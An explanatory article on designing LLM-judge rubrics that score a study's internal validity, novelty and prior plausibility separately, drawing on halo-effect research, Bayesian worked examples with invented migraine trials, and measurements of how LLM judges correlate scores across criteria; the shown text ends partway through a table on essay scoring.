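# Scoring soundness, novelty and prior plausibility separately in language-model judges

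## Three questions about a piece of research, and how their answers blur

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score text against stated criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives a question, one or more answers, and a rubric that defines each criterion and its scale. The judge then scores a single answer, picks the better of two, or compares an answer with a reference answer. The method needs no human annotators. In an early result, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on one set of chatbot questions about as well as the humans agreed with each other, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). LLM judges have since become a standard way to evaluate other models, and researchers now also use them to review research.

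The simplest judge returns one number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has the judge rate a response's helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with a single integer from 1 to 10. An accurate but muddled answer and a clear but wrong one might both get a 5, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from the score. A factorized rubric avoids this by giving each quality its own scale, and is meant to keep the scores independent. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental abilities at once, uses rubrics in which each item covers exactly one aspect of the answer and its score should not depend on any other item. A rubric's author can make sure that an item covers one aspect, but independence is harder to ensure because it also depends on how the judge applies the item.

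Human reviewers already score some of these qualities separately. The 2026 review form of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, has separate scores for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Under its guidance, reviewers should assess each dimension separately, soundness is distinct from impact, and an exciting idea must meet the same technical standard as a dull one. None of the four scores is for how likely the paper's claim was to begin with, so a reviewer who finds the claim hard to believe will probably express that doubt in the soundness score.

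There are three questions to keep apart: whether the work is sound, whether it is new, and whether its claim was likely beforehand. They need four definitions, because people use "sound" both for a well-built study and for one that settles the matter. A small, careful study can be well built and still settle very little.

### Four versions of one trial

As an example, take four reports of invented trials, each testing a tablet for preventing migraine. All four claim that the tablet works and give the same reduction in monthly migraine days. They differ in the design of the trial and in what the tablet contains.

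In the sound design, researchers randomly assign 240 patients to the tablet or a placebo, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which ("double-blind"), the researchers choose the outcome measure in advance, and 5% of patients drop out. In the flawed design, everyone knows who is taking the tablet ("open-label"), the researchers choose the outcome measure after seeing the data, and 35% of the patients in one arm drop out. The tablet is either an established preventive drug or a homeopathic remedy, which is typically diluted until little or none of the original substance remains.

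*Internal validity* is whether the design and reasoning would support the inference drawn, whatever the conclusion is. The flawed trial fails here whether the tablet contains the drug or the homeopathic dilution. Patients who know they are on a treatment tend to report feeling better. If a third of one arm leaves, those who stay may be the ones who were improving anyway. A researcher who looks through ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%, of finding at least one "effect" of a useless tablet.

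*Evidential strength* is how much more probable the reported results are if the claim is true than if it is false, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If an effective tablet would produce a positive result in the sound trial 80% of the time, and a useless tablet 5% of the time, the ratio is 80/5, or 16. If the figures for the flawed trial are 90% and 40%, its ratio is 2.25. Even that is generous, because the 40% accounts only for the choice among outcomes, not for the unblinded patients or the dropouts.

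The sound trial in this example also provides the stronger evidence, but validity and strength are different properties. If the trial had 24 patients instead of 240, its design would be just as good, but a tablet that works would produce a positive result only about 14% of the time. The ratio would drop to just under 3, which is close to the flawed trial's ratio.

*Prior plausibility* is how probable the claim was before this study's evidence. Readers will disagree about the exact figures, but as an illustration we can use 90% for the established drug and 0.1% for the homeopathic dilution. Bayes' rule combines prior plausibility with evidential strength by multiplying the odds on the claim before the study by the likelihood ratio, which gives the odds after it.

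| Version | Internal validity | Chance beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established drug, sound design | High | 90% | 16 | 99% |
| Homeopathic dilution, sound design | High | 0.1% | 16 | 1.6% |
| Established drug, flawed design | Low | 90% | 2.25 | 95% |
| Homeopathic dilution, flawed design | Low | 0.1% | 2.25 | 0.2% |

The claim in the flawed drug trial has a 95% chance of being true, and the claim in the sound homeopathic trial has a 1.6% chance. A judge who answers "do I believe this?" instead of "is this study well made?" will therefore rank the two studies in the wrong order for validity, and the ranking will seem reasonable.

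*Novelty* is how far the claim or method differs from identified earlier work. It is separate from plausibility, though people often treat the two as opposites because they equate newness with surprise. The claim for the homeopathic tablet is implausible but old, since homeopathy dates from the 1790s and researchers were already running randomised trials of it for migraine in the 1990s. A claim can be both new and plausible, like one about the established drug in a slow-release form that nobody has tested yet. Novelty can also change while the study stays the same. If a forgotten plan for the same trial, never carried out, turned up in an archive, the design would be less original than everyone thought, but the study's validity, its evidence and the odds on its claim would not change.

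Reviewers' remarks show this dependence on earlier work. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) collects comments on novelty from reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another machine-learning conference. One reviewer praised a paper as "the first work I have seen" to attempt a certain technique. Another marked a paper down as a "procedural integration of existing components" and named the four components. Both remarks are comparisons that a reader could check against the earlier papers. A third reviewer combined novelty with importance, crediting a submission with a "completely new, critical, and timely research problem". An extraction step also picked out some comments as signals of novelty that a human annotator judged to have nothing to do with novelty.

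### Where the definitions run together

Soundness can at least be asked about separately. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge the methods of a research proposal without seeing the results. It contains 1,099 proposals, made from ICLR submissions by removing the results and any hints about acceptance. Of these, 458 come from submissions that the original reviewers scored low for soundness, and 641 from submissions they scored high. A model cannot mark a method down for an odd finding, because the findings have been removed. The reviewers had read the full papers, though, so their soundness scores could already reflect a dislike of the conclusions. The paper calls these scores proxies, and experts also annotated a subset from the proposals alone.

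*PaperCritic* (2026), a project that trains AI reviewers to assess soundness, defines soundness in a way that includes some questions of novelty. Its labelling instructions count critical comments as concerning soundness if they raise standard problems such as missing baselines, unfair comparisons, missing steps in a proof, or claims that go beyond the evidence. They also include comments about novelty and closely related work that argue the paper has not stated or supported its central contribution clearly enough to evaluate. A novelty comment falls outside soundness only if it does not seriously challenge whether the contribution is "established, distinct, or justified".

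"Distinct" describes novelty. Considering novelty is fair when a paper's main claim is that it did something first, because an earlier paper that did the same thing refutes that claim. But most claims are about the world, and "the drug prevents migraine" is no less well supported if someone has already shown it. A reviewer trained on labels like these could learn to mark down a careful replication as unsound.

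### Halo

Raters blur criteria even when the criteria are clearly defined. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Edward Thorndike (1920) returned to a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations. Supervisors had rated the same men for intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other qualities, and the ratings were very highly and very evenly correlated. Thorndike concluded that the raters could not judge a person's qualities separately. They thought of the man as rather good or rather inferior in general, and proceeded to "color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling". He described this as a halo belonging to the person as a whole, and the bias is now called the halo effect.

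Thorndike found the same pattern in ratings of army officers. Averaged over three raters, physique correlated .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character (a correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlations could be much higher for a single rater. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. The evenness of these correlations is the main sign that the judge did not rate the qualities separately. Intelligence might well help a man lead, but it is hard to see why it should go with a good build almost as closely. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". He had no independent measure of how closely the qualities go together, so his case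 rests on what anyone would expect.

Because of this gap, William Cooper's 1981 review of the research distinguished *true halo*, which is correlation that exists in the things being rated, from *illusory halo*, which is correlation that the rater adds. True halo arises, for example, because a research group that randomises properly is also more likely to write clearly and know the literature. Cooper listed several sources of illusory halo. The rater may have seen too little and fall back on a general impression, or may let one striking feature determine the other ratings. The rater may also lack motivation or knowledge, or fill gaps in memory with beliefs about which qualities usually go together. Finally, the categories may be too abstract to tell apart, which is the source a rubric writer can do most about. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin,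 2022) draws a similar distinction between judgmental bias and actual overlap among the criteria.

In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) estimated how much of the correlation between trait scores is illusory. They had raters score 2,000 student essays for development, organization, voice and conventions (such as spelling and grammar). Four groups of raters scored one trait each, so that no rater's score on one trait could affect their score on another. A fifth group scored all four traits. Correlations between traits ranged from .42 to .62 when a different group scored each trait, and from .55 to .75 when the same raters scored all four. The correlation between development and organization, for instance, rose from .56 to .73.

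Most of the correlation appeared even when different raters scored each trait, and sharing a rater added a good deal more. The comparison is imperfect because Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to the groups at random. The single-trait raters also read the whole essay, so bad spelling could still have lowered the score from a rater who was judging only voice. The separately assigned scores in fact correlated more than the traits alone could account for, which the researchers found odd and did not explain.

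Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) were more pessimistic. In *Nature and consequences of halo error*, they argued that the standard account of halo was wrong or doubtful in all its main parts, including the assumption that halo does harm. Since researchers could not separate true from illusory halo, they proposed that applied studies stop using halo indices as outcome measures. Similar caution applies to language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that when they score essays, raw correlations between traits mostly reflect real overlap in ability and are not proof of halo. Still, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike's and Cooper's work on human raters as part of its reason for having judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs.

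The four-version trial avoids the problem of true halo, at least for one pair of qualities. The sound drug trial and the sound homeopathic trial have the same methods, word for word, so a real difference in validity can't explain why a judge would give them different validity scores. The gap between the scores is a *leak*, a change in one criterion's score caused by a quality that the criterion is meant to ignore.

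### What a leak costs the author

Suppose a critic gives the sound drug trial 5 out of 5 for validity and the sound homeopathic trial 3. The author of the homeopathic trial will read the 3 as a fault in the method and go looking for it. They might recruit more patients, add a check on the blinding, or chase the last 5% who dropped out. None of this addresses the actual objection, which was to the tablet. (Whether an implausible result is itself evidence of some hidden error is a real argument, but even someone who accepts it has not found the error.)

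A low score for prior plausibility would have been more useful to the same author. It would mean that the trial is fine but the claim needs much more evidence than one trial can give. Based on the figures in the table, the homeopathic claim would need three independent positive trials of this quality to become more likely than not. The author could act on that without changing the method.

A leak between scores can also raise a score that should be low. If the flawed drug trial gets a 4 for validity because everybody knows the drug works, its author isn't told that the outcome should have been fixed in advance, and may well run the next trial the same way on a drug whose effects are unknown.

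## Deciding what the validity score leaves out and how the scores combine

A reviewer who gives the sound homeopathic trial a 3 for validity can defend the score, because a trial report never shows everything that happened. A pharmacist may have mixed real drug into a batch, or a nurse may have revealed who was on the placebo. Errors like these can produce a positive result, and the homeopathic tablet almost certainly can't, so a positive result should make a reader suspect an error. If that is right, the 3 may not be a leak, because the reviewer has used the conclusion to learn something about the method.

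The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar argument in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a chapter of his posthumous textbook. He discussed a Mrs Stewart, whose experimental results seemed to show extrasensory perception (ESP). Jaynes could think of many other explanations, including deception, and found them all more plausible than ESP, so more impressive data only made him surer that somebody was cheating.

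Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) extends the worry to whole fields. The essay treats parapsychology, the study of psychic phenomena, as a control group for the rest of science. Most people think psychic phenomena don't exist, yet parapsychologists get positive results about as easily as researchers in ordinary fields. If the phenomena don't exist, studies that meet the usual scientific standards can still produce a steady supply of false positives. That comparison is an impression, not a measured rate, and a parapsychologist would reject the premise. But the reviewer's defence depends only on the weaker point that hidden errors sometimes happen, which nobody disputes. In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Few physicists believed the result, and the team kept checking. The next year it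 found a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

### Koehler's experiments

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran two studies of whether scientists rate evidence higher when it agrees with their beliefs. The first was a laboratory experiment with 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. As MacCoun (1998) describes it in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed the students research reports with either high-quality or low-quality evidence. The students gave higher quality ratings to reports that agreed with the beliefs he had instilled, and the gap was wider among those with strong beliefs. Because the issues were fictitious, the students had no reputation or earlier work to protect, so loyalty to a side probably doesn't explain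 much of the result.

*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes the second study, which used a real dispute. Koehler posted questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics. Replies came from 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74 people) and 30% of the skeptics (about 39). Each respondent judged an invented report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to pick up by telepathy what a "sender" elsewhere is looking at. The main versions of the report combined good or bad methods with positive or negative results. The good and bad methods differed in how the experimenters randomised, how they separated sender from receiver, and whether the judges were blind. Respondents answered nine questions on seven-point scales.

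Both camps gave better ratings to the experiment whose result suited them. MacCoun reports that the effect was stronger among the skeptics, but Ersby adds that this difference was only marginally significant (p below 0.10). About 39 skeptics were spread over four versions of the report, so it would be unwise to rely on this difference. Ersby also reports that the written comments were mostly negative whichever version respondents had read, and that high-quality reports did not draw significantly fewer negative comments than low-quality ones.

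In both studies the agreement effect was larger for general judgments of a report than for specific, analytical ones, though specific questions did not remove it. This matters for rubrics because a question like "Is this good research?" leaves more room for the reader's beliefs than a question about the randomisation does.

Later studies had similar results. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 participants state a belief about a study's outcome before reading the report. Participants rated the methodology more positively when the outcome confirmed their belief. Training doesn't seem to remove this bias. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, a conference poster by Doebel and Hassani (2023), found that beliefs about the hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more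 than undergraduates.

None of this is necessarily a mistake. Koehler included a Bayesian analysis and concluded that the pattern "may be normatively defensible", but also gave arguments against a Bayesian approach to scientific judgment. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, built a formal model that covers both Bayesian and biased learning, because people who reason correctly from different starting beliefs can also respond differently to the same evidence. A gap between two readers' ratings therefore doesn't show that either reasoned badly. It helps to work out how large a gap good reasoning would produce.

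### How much suspicion is rational

The sound trial's likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, raised the probability of the homeopathic claim from 0.1% to about 1.6%. If a claim about a new drug started at 50%, perhaps because the drug did well in early tests, the same positive result would raise it to about 94%.

If the trial also has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and a flawed trial gives a positive result half the time whether or not the tablet works, then a positive result can come about in three ways. For the drug claim, the probability that the claim is true and an unflawed trial gives a positive result is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.38. The probability that the claim is false and an unflawed trial gives a positive result by chance is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.024. The probability that the trial is flawed and gives a positive result is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dividing each number by the sum of all three gives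 the probability of each explanation given a positive result. The same steps work for the homeopathic claim.

| Explanation of the positive result | Claim that started at 50% | Claim that started at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, no hidden flaw | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| Claim false, chance false alarm, no hidden flaw | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Hidden flaw | 5.8% | 34.1% |

So the reviewer is right to suspect the homeopathic trial more than the drug trial, and suspecting them equally would be an error in probability. The trials have the same methods and had the same 5% chance of a flaw before anyone saw a result, but the chance is now about 34% for the homeopathic trial and about 6% for the drug trial.

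Even for the homeopathic claim, the table shows that in nearly two cases out of three the researchers did everything properly and were unlucky. On these figures, a reviewer who writes "there must be something wrong with the method" would be mistaken more often than not. If the rate of hidden flaws were high enough, a flaw would become the more likely explanation.

The suspicion also depends on the direction in which the flaw biases the result. It grows because this flaw yields positive results half the time, ten times as often as an unflawed trial of a useless tablet. A flaw that only added noise, making the trial more likely to miss a real effect, wouldn't explain a surprising positive result. If the homeopathic trial had come out negative, the chance of a flaw would have fallen to about 2.7%. Since the design is the same in either case, a score that depends on whether the result was positive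 or negative can't be a score for the design.

### Counting the prior twice

The reviewer is right to be suspicious, but the suspicion does not belong in the validity score. When the possible flaw is included, a tablet that works gives a positive result with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785, and a useless tablet does so with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0725. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 0.785/0.0725, or about 10.8. This weakens the evidence equally for both claims, because the calculation does not use their prior plausibility. Combined with the two priors, the new ratio gives the drug claim a probability of about 92% and the homeopathic claim about 1.1%.

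Those answers already include all the suspicion that the trial deserves. The 34% in the table came from the same calculation, with the same low prior as an input. Suppose the reviewer now treats that 34% as a reason to trust the trial less, and recalculates the strength of the evidence as if the chance of a flaw had been 34% from the start. The likelihood ratio drops to about 3.4. Applying the 0.1% prior then gives the claim a probability of about 0.34%, less than a third of the correct figure, because the low prior has been counted twice, once in the validity score and once as the prior itself. The same mistake barely affects the drug claim, since its chance of a flaw only rises from 5% to 5.8%.

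The difference compounds over several studies. With a ratio of 10.8, three independent positive trials are still enough to make the homeopathic claim more likely than not, while a reviewer who gave every trial the discounted ratio of 3.4 would need six.

Psychologists made the same complaint long before anyone used a language model as a judge. In a well-known experiment that MacCoun describes, Lord and colleagues (1979) gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, whichever research design that study used. Lord and colleagues did not think this preference was the main failing. They objected to the students' "readiness to use evidence to bolster the very theory or belief" that had justified the lopsided reading in the first place. (They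 also reported that the students' opinions moved further apart, which MacCoun considers much less well supported than the biased ratings.)

MacCoun similarly says that people can defensibly bring different priors to a study if they estimate the strength of its evidence soundly and combine that estimate coherently with their priors. He adds that much of the research on bias finds errors in how people estimate the evidence, whatever their priors. Koehler's defence therefore covers a rating of how likely a study is, all things considered, to be free of error, but not a rating that will later be used in a calculation as a measure of the evidence.

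If a judge lowers a validity score because the claim is implausible, the prior counts twice whenever somebody applies it again. With a factorized rubric somebody will, since the rubric has a separate score for prior plausibility. It can also happen when a journal asks only for a soundness score, because readers have priors of their own. An editor who already doubts homeopathy and then sees a 3 for validity will naturally take the 3 as a second reason for doubt. A defender of the lower score could fairly reply that the prior counts only once if every reader takes that single score as final, though the soundness score would still include a judgment of plausibility.

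### The visible design, and a field for hidden error

The validity score should therefore cover the design a reader can see, including randomisation, blinding, dropouts, the choice of outcome, and whether the conclusion follows from the analysis. A practical test is whether the judge could have given the same score before learning the study's results. *Of preferences and priors* uses this idea to measure bias in people with strong political views. Some participants rated a study's quality before they knew whether its results suited their politics, and their ratings served as the impartial benchmark for participants who did know. What people wanted to be true and what they already believed each shifted the informed ratings away from the benchmark.

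The test needs one exception, because some faults are visible only in the results. If a trial reports 240 patients but its results table adds up to 228, with no mention of the other 12, the judge should lower its validity score. The report is inconsistent regardless of what the tablet contained. A result that conflicts only with the judge's beliefs about homeopathy should affect the plausibility score instead.

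Visible features of a study also affect how likely hidden flaws are. The 5% in the example might be 2% for a trial that kept its allocation list with an outside pharmacy and published its raw data, and 15% for one that did neither. These features can properly raise or lower the validity score, since they would do so for any claim. The parapsychology argument also applies to any claim, because if research that meets the usual standards produces false positives more often than we thought, the evidence for ordinary claims is weaker too.

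A judge can also be unfair without mentioning plausibility. MacCoun cites Edwards and Smith (1996), who found that people scrutinise evidence more extensively when it contradicts their beliefs. A reviewer who spends an hour looking for faults in the homeopathic trial and ten minutes on the drug trial will find more faults in the homeopathic one, and every fault may be real. To score the visible design, a judge has to check both trials for the same things with the same effort.

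Suspicion of hidden error then gets its own field. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that judgments of plausibility should play an important role in evaluating research, and that theory can guide them when there is no direct earlier evidence. A separate field lets the judge record such a judgment without presenting it as a fault in the method. The entry should give the probability of hidden error after seeing the result (34% in the example), the kind of error suspected, and a check that would reveal it. The check should be one the author can carry out, such as testing the remaining tablets for the active drug. Anyone who then calculates the odds on the claim should start from the original 5%, not the 34%.

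The field also helps in deciding what kind of replication to ask for. Three positive trials with independent chances of a flaw would bring the probability of the homeopathic claim to about 56%. If the same team ran all three with the same batch of tablets, so that they shared any flaw, the probability would be about 7%. The visible design could be equally good in both cases, so a validity score would not show that the second set of trials is much weaker evidence.

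### Combining the scores

Editors and funders often want one number or one decision. Suppose the sound trials score 5 out of 5 for validity and the flawed ones score 2, while the established drug scores 5 for prior plausibility and the homeopathic dilution scores 1. The sound homeopathic trial and the flawed drug trial are the hard cases, because which one ranks higher depends on the rule for combining the scores.

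| Rule | Homeopathic dilution, sound design | Established drug, flawed design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of validity and plausibility | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Validity of at least 4 required | Passes | Fails |
| Bayesian combination | 1.1% likely to be true | 95% likely to be true |
| No total | Validity 5, plausibility 1 | Validity 2, plausibility 5 |

A *weighted average* is the usual choice, but it is the weakest option here because it lets a believable claim make up for a bad method. With equal weights, the flawed drug trial wins, and the sound homeopathic trial overtakes it only when validity carries more than four-sevenths of the weight (about 57%). We can't determine from the studies whether the weight should be above or below that threshold. It is also unclear whether plausibility should raise or lower the combined score. Someone choosing a treatment wants claims that are likely to be true,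 while a journal may prefer to publish unexpected results because they are more likely to change minds. Novelty has a similar problem, since a replication scores low on it by design.

Using *validity as a gate* prevents the trade. A study has to reach a minimum validity score before anyone considers its other scores, so the flawed drug trial fails however much we believe in the drug. The ICML guidance is somewhat similar, since it holds exciting ideas to the same technical standard as dull ones. However, leaks do more harm under a gate. If a judge's disbelief lowers the sound homeopathic trial's validity score from 5 to 3, an equal-weight average falls by only one point, but the trial fails a gate set at 4. Someone should therefore test the judge for leaks before using a gate. The gate also lets through the careful trial with only 24 patients, unless evidential strength has its own minimum.

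The *Bayesian combination* estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and it's the only one of these rules with a justification for its arithmetic. It also requires the most input. A validity score of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so someone has to use the judge's assessment to estimate how likely a positive result would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The answer then depends heavily on the prior. If a second reader puts the homeopathic claim at 1% beforehand instead of 0.1%, the same trial leaves it at about 10% instead of 1.1%. It is therefore usually better to report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. The formula has no term for novelty, so whether anyone has made the claim before matters only to the extent that the earlier work changes the prior.

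A probability still isn't a decision. MacCoun gives a simple rule for getting from one to the other, which is to accept the claim if its probability exceeds

p* = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false negative + cost of a false positive).

If accepting a false claim would be four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Any stricter standard for some claims belongs in this threshold. A regulator who worries that patients will give up a working drug for a useless tablet can openly raise it and leave the validity score unchanged. MacCoun notes that such a threshold can justify only yes-or-no verdicts, not differences in how two judges read the strength of the same evidence. The rule also separates the claim from the study. At a threshold of 80%, the flawed drug trial's claim is still accepted, but an editor could agree that the drug works and still refuse to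 publish the trial.

Both skeptics and believers can benefit from keeping these steps separate. In *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, published in the *Journal of Parapsychology*, Williams complains that skeptics demand different standards of evidence for psychic phenomena without settling what those standards are. He discusses a Bayesian framework as a way to make everyone's assumptions explicit. Williams isn't a neutral party, but his complaint holds whether or not the phenomena are real, because nobody can plan a study around a validity standard that rises whenever the result is unwelcome.

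The remaining option is to *report the scores without a total*. This is the right default when readers have different purposes, since a patient, an editor and the trial's author each need different parts of the assessment. Readers then have more work to do, and they may well average the scores themselves. When an organisation needs a total, it should set the rule for combining the scores in advance and have a program apply it, because a judge asked for an overall verdict may give one that doesn't follow from its own criterion scores.

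### Two institutions that score importance apart from rigour

The life-science journal eLife has gone furthest in avoiding a total score. It no longer accepts or rejects papers after peer review. Instead, editors and reviewers write a short public assessment of each paper, using a fixed vocabulary to rate two qualities separately. From lowest to highest, they rate the significance of the findings as *useful*, *valuable*, *important*, *fundamental* or *landmark*, and the strength of support as *inadequate*, *incomplete*, *solid*, *convincing*, *compelling* or *exceptional*.

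One of the journal's made-up examples shows why separate ratings are useful. A paper reports a new way in which mammalian cells move, and the assessment describes the discovery as *fundamental*, some of the imaging as *compelling* and the functional analyses as *inadequate*. A single grade would have fallen somewhere in the middle. With separate ratings, the authors learn which experiments to redo, and other readers learn that the finding would matter "if confirmed".

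Authors seem to respond to the terms. eLife compared the terms given to the first and revised versions of 2,051 articles. Of the few that began as *inadequate*, 22 (53.7%) reached *solid* or better. Most of those that began as *convincing* or *compelling* kept the same term. The analysis had no comparison group that received a single overall grade, so we can't tell from these figures whether separate terms caused the improvement.

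The vocabulary has weaknesses that a rubric for an LLM judge could easily copy. *Finding the right words to evaluate research*, an experiment on how readers interpret the terms, starts from the observation that pairs like *important* and *valuable* look like synonyms, and that readers may not see which ranks higher. The strength scale also mixes internal validity with how fully the evidence supports the claims, which this kind of rubric should separate. *Convincing* describes appropriate and validated methods, while *incomplete* means that the evidence only partly supports the main claims. Neither scale covers prior plausibility, so an editor who finds a claim hard to believe has to say so in a sentence or choose a lower term for strength.

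The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) separates similar qualities when it reviews grant applications. Under the simplified framework it introduced in January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for rigour and feasibility. Innovation therefore stays out of the rigour score, unlike in the labels PaperCritic's developers used. Reviewers judge the applicants' expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. They then add an overall impact score, which they reach by judgment and not by a formula, so a doubt they kept out of the rigour score can still affect the overall one. The applications describe research that nobody has done yet, so reviewers have no surprising result to make them suspect a hidden flaw.

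## Do language-model judges score criteria independently?

Separate scales for validity, novelty and plausibility only help if the judge assesses each one independently. Researchers have measured the correlations between LLM judges' scores on different criteria for chat answers, student essays and finance papers. These correlations range from above 0.9 to slightly below zero, even though every judge produced all its scores in a single call (*joint scoring*).

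### Chat answers

The highest figures come from *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena-Hard Auto. This benchmark has 500 hard questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For each question, a judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

The rubric's five criteria were correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each one, the judge wrote a short justification and chose a verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

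The instruction not to mix criteria doesn't seem to have worked. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

Feuer and colleagues also proposed two measures for auditing a rubric. The first, *schematic adherence*, is how well the overall verdict follows from the criterion scores. They fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict *o* from the five scores *f*:

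o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way, and kept whichever version fitted better. They then measured the share of variance in the overall verdicts that the regression explains, which would be 100% for a judge that always averaged its five scores.

The regression left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For QwQ-32B, it left 52% unexplained when the judge reasoned before answering and about 60% when it didn't. The share was highest for DeepSeek-R1-32B, at 71% with reasoning and 87% to 90% without.

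Some of this comes from the study's method rather than a flaw in the judges. The prompt instructed the judges to reweight the criteria for each question, and a regression with one fixed set of weights leaves the effects of that reweighting unexplained. Software also extracted the verdicts from the judges' text and recorded "no preference" when extraction failed. Extraction failed in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but in 8% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setting.

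The second measure, *psychometric validity*, is meant to capture whether the criteria give consistent results and pick out different things. It averages three parts:

validity = ⅓ × (mean α + mean CLR + (1 − mean HTMT))

Cronbach's alpha (α) is high when a criterion's scores are consistent across questions, so that a model that scores well on correctness for some questions also does so for the rest. The cross-loading ratio (CLR) comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that explain the correlations among many scores. It is the strength of a criterion's link to its own hidden variable divided by the strength of its strongest link to any other, and the researchers rescale it so that a ratio of 1.5 becomes 0.5. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within the same criterion. If it is near 1, correctness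 scores are about as closely related to style scores as to each other.

The average can hide whether a judge separates the criteria, which is what matters for a factorized rubric. A judge with an α of 0.95, a rescaled CLR of 0.10 and an HTMT of 0.98 doesn't separate the criteria, and its average is 0.36. A judge with values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.62 for the same measures also averages 0.36, though its main problem is inconsistency. It's better to read the CLR and HTMT on their own.

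The criteria agree closely with one another yet predict the verdict badly, most likely because the two results describe different levels. The unexplained variance concerns single verdicts, while the rank correlations probably describe how judges order whole models over many questions, where the quirks of single verdicts average out. If all five scores for an answer were nearly equal, any weighting would give nearly the same total, and a judge that used the scores at all would be easy to predict. An author gets a verdict on one paper, so 0.93 may well overstate the halo they would face.

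### Student essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli tries to remove the true halo before measuring what is left. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, then had 12 judges from four providers score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times, giving each of the exam's five competencies a score from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

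Sunkavalli then fitted a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. If a judge's residuals rise and fall together across essays, the judge is marking whole essays up or down by more than the model can account for. A judge's *residual halo* is the average correlation between its residuals on different competencies.

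The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, and the residual halo from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.264. So most of the apparent halo in the raw correlations disappears once the analysis allows for good essays being good in several ways, but some remains for every judge. At least part of the remainder comes from the judging rather than the essays, because it roughly halved for a group of cheaper judges when they scored each competency in a separate call.

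To see whether 0.264 is high, Sunkavalli ran a pre-registered comparison with trained human raters, using a collection of English essays in which two raters had scored each essay on several traits. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges' mean was 0.116 higher than the pooled human figure, which exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

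That comparison set Portuguese essays and one rubric against English essays and another. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the human raters' traits, and fitted a single model to the people and the judges together. The result reversed:

| Residual halo, same essays and traits | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
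| Second set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

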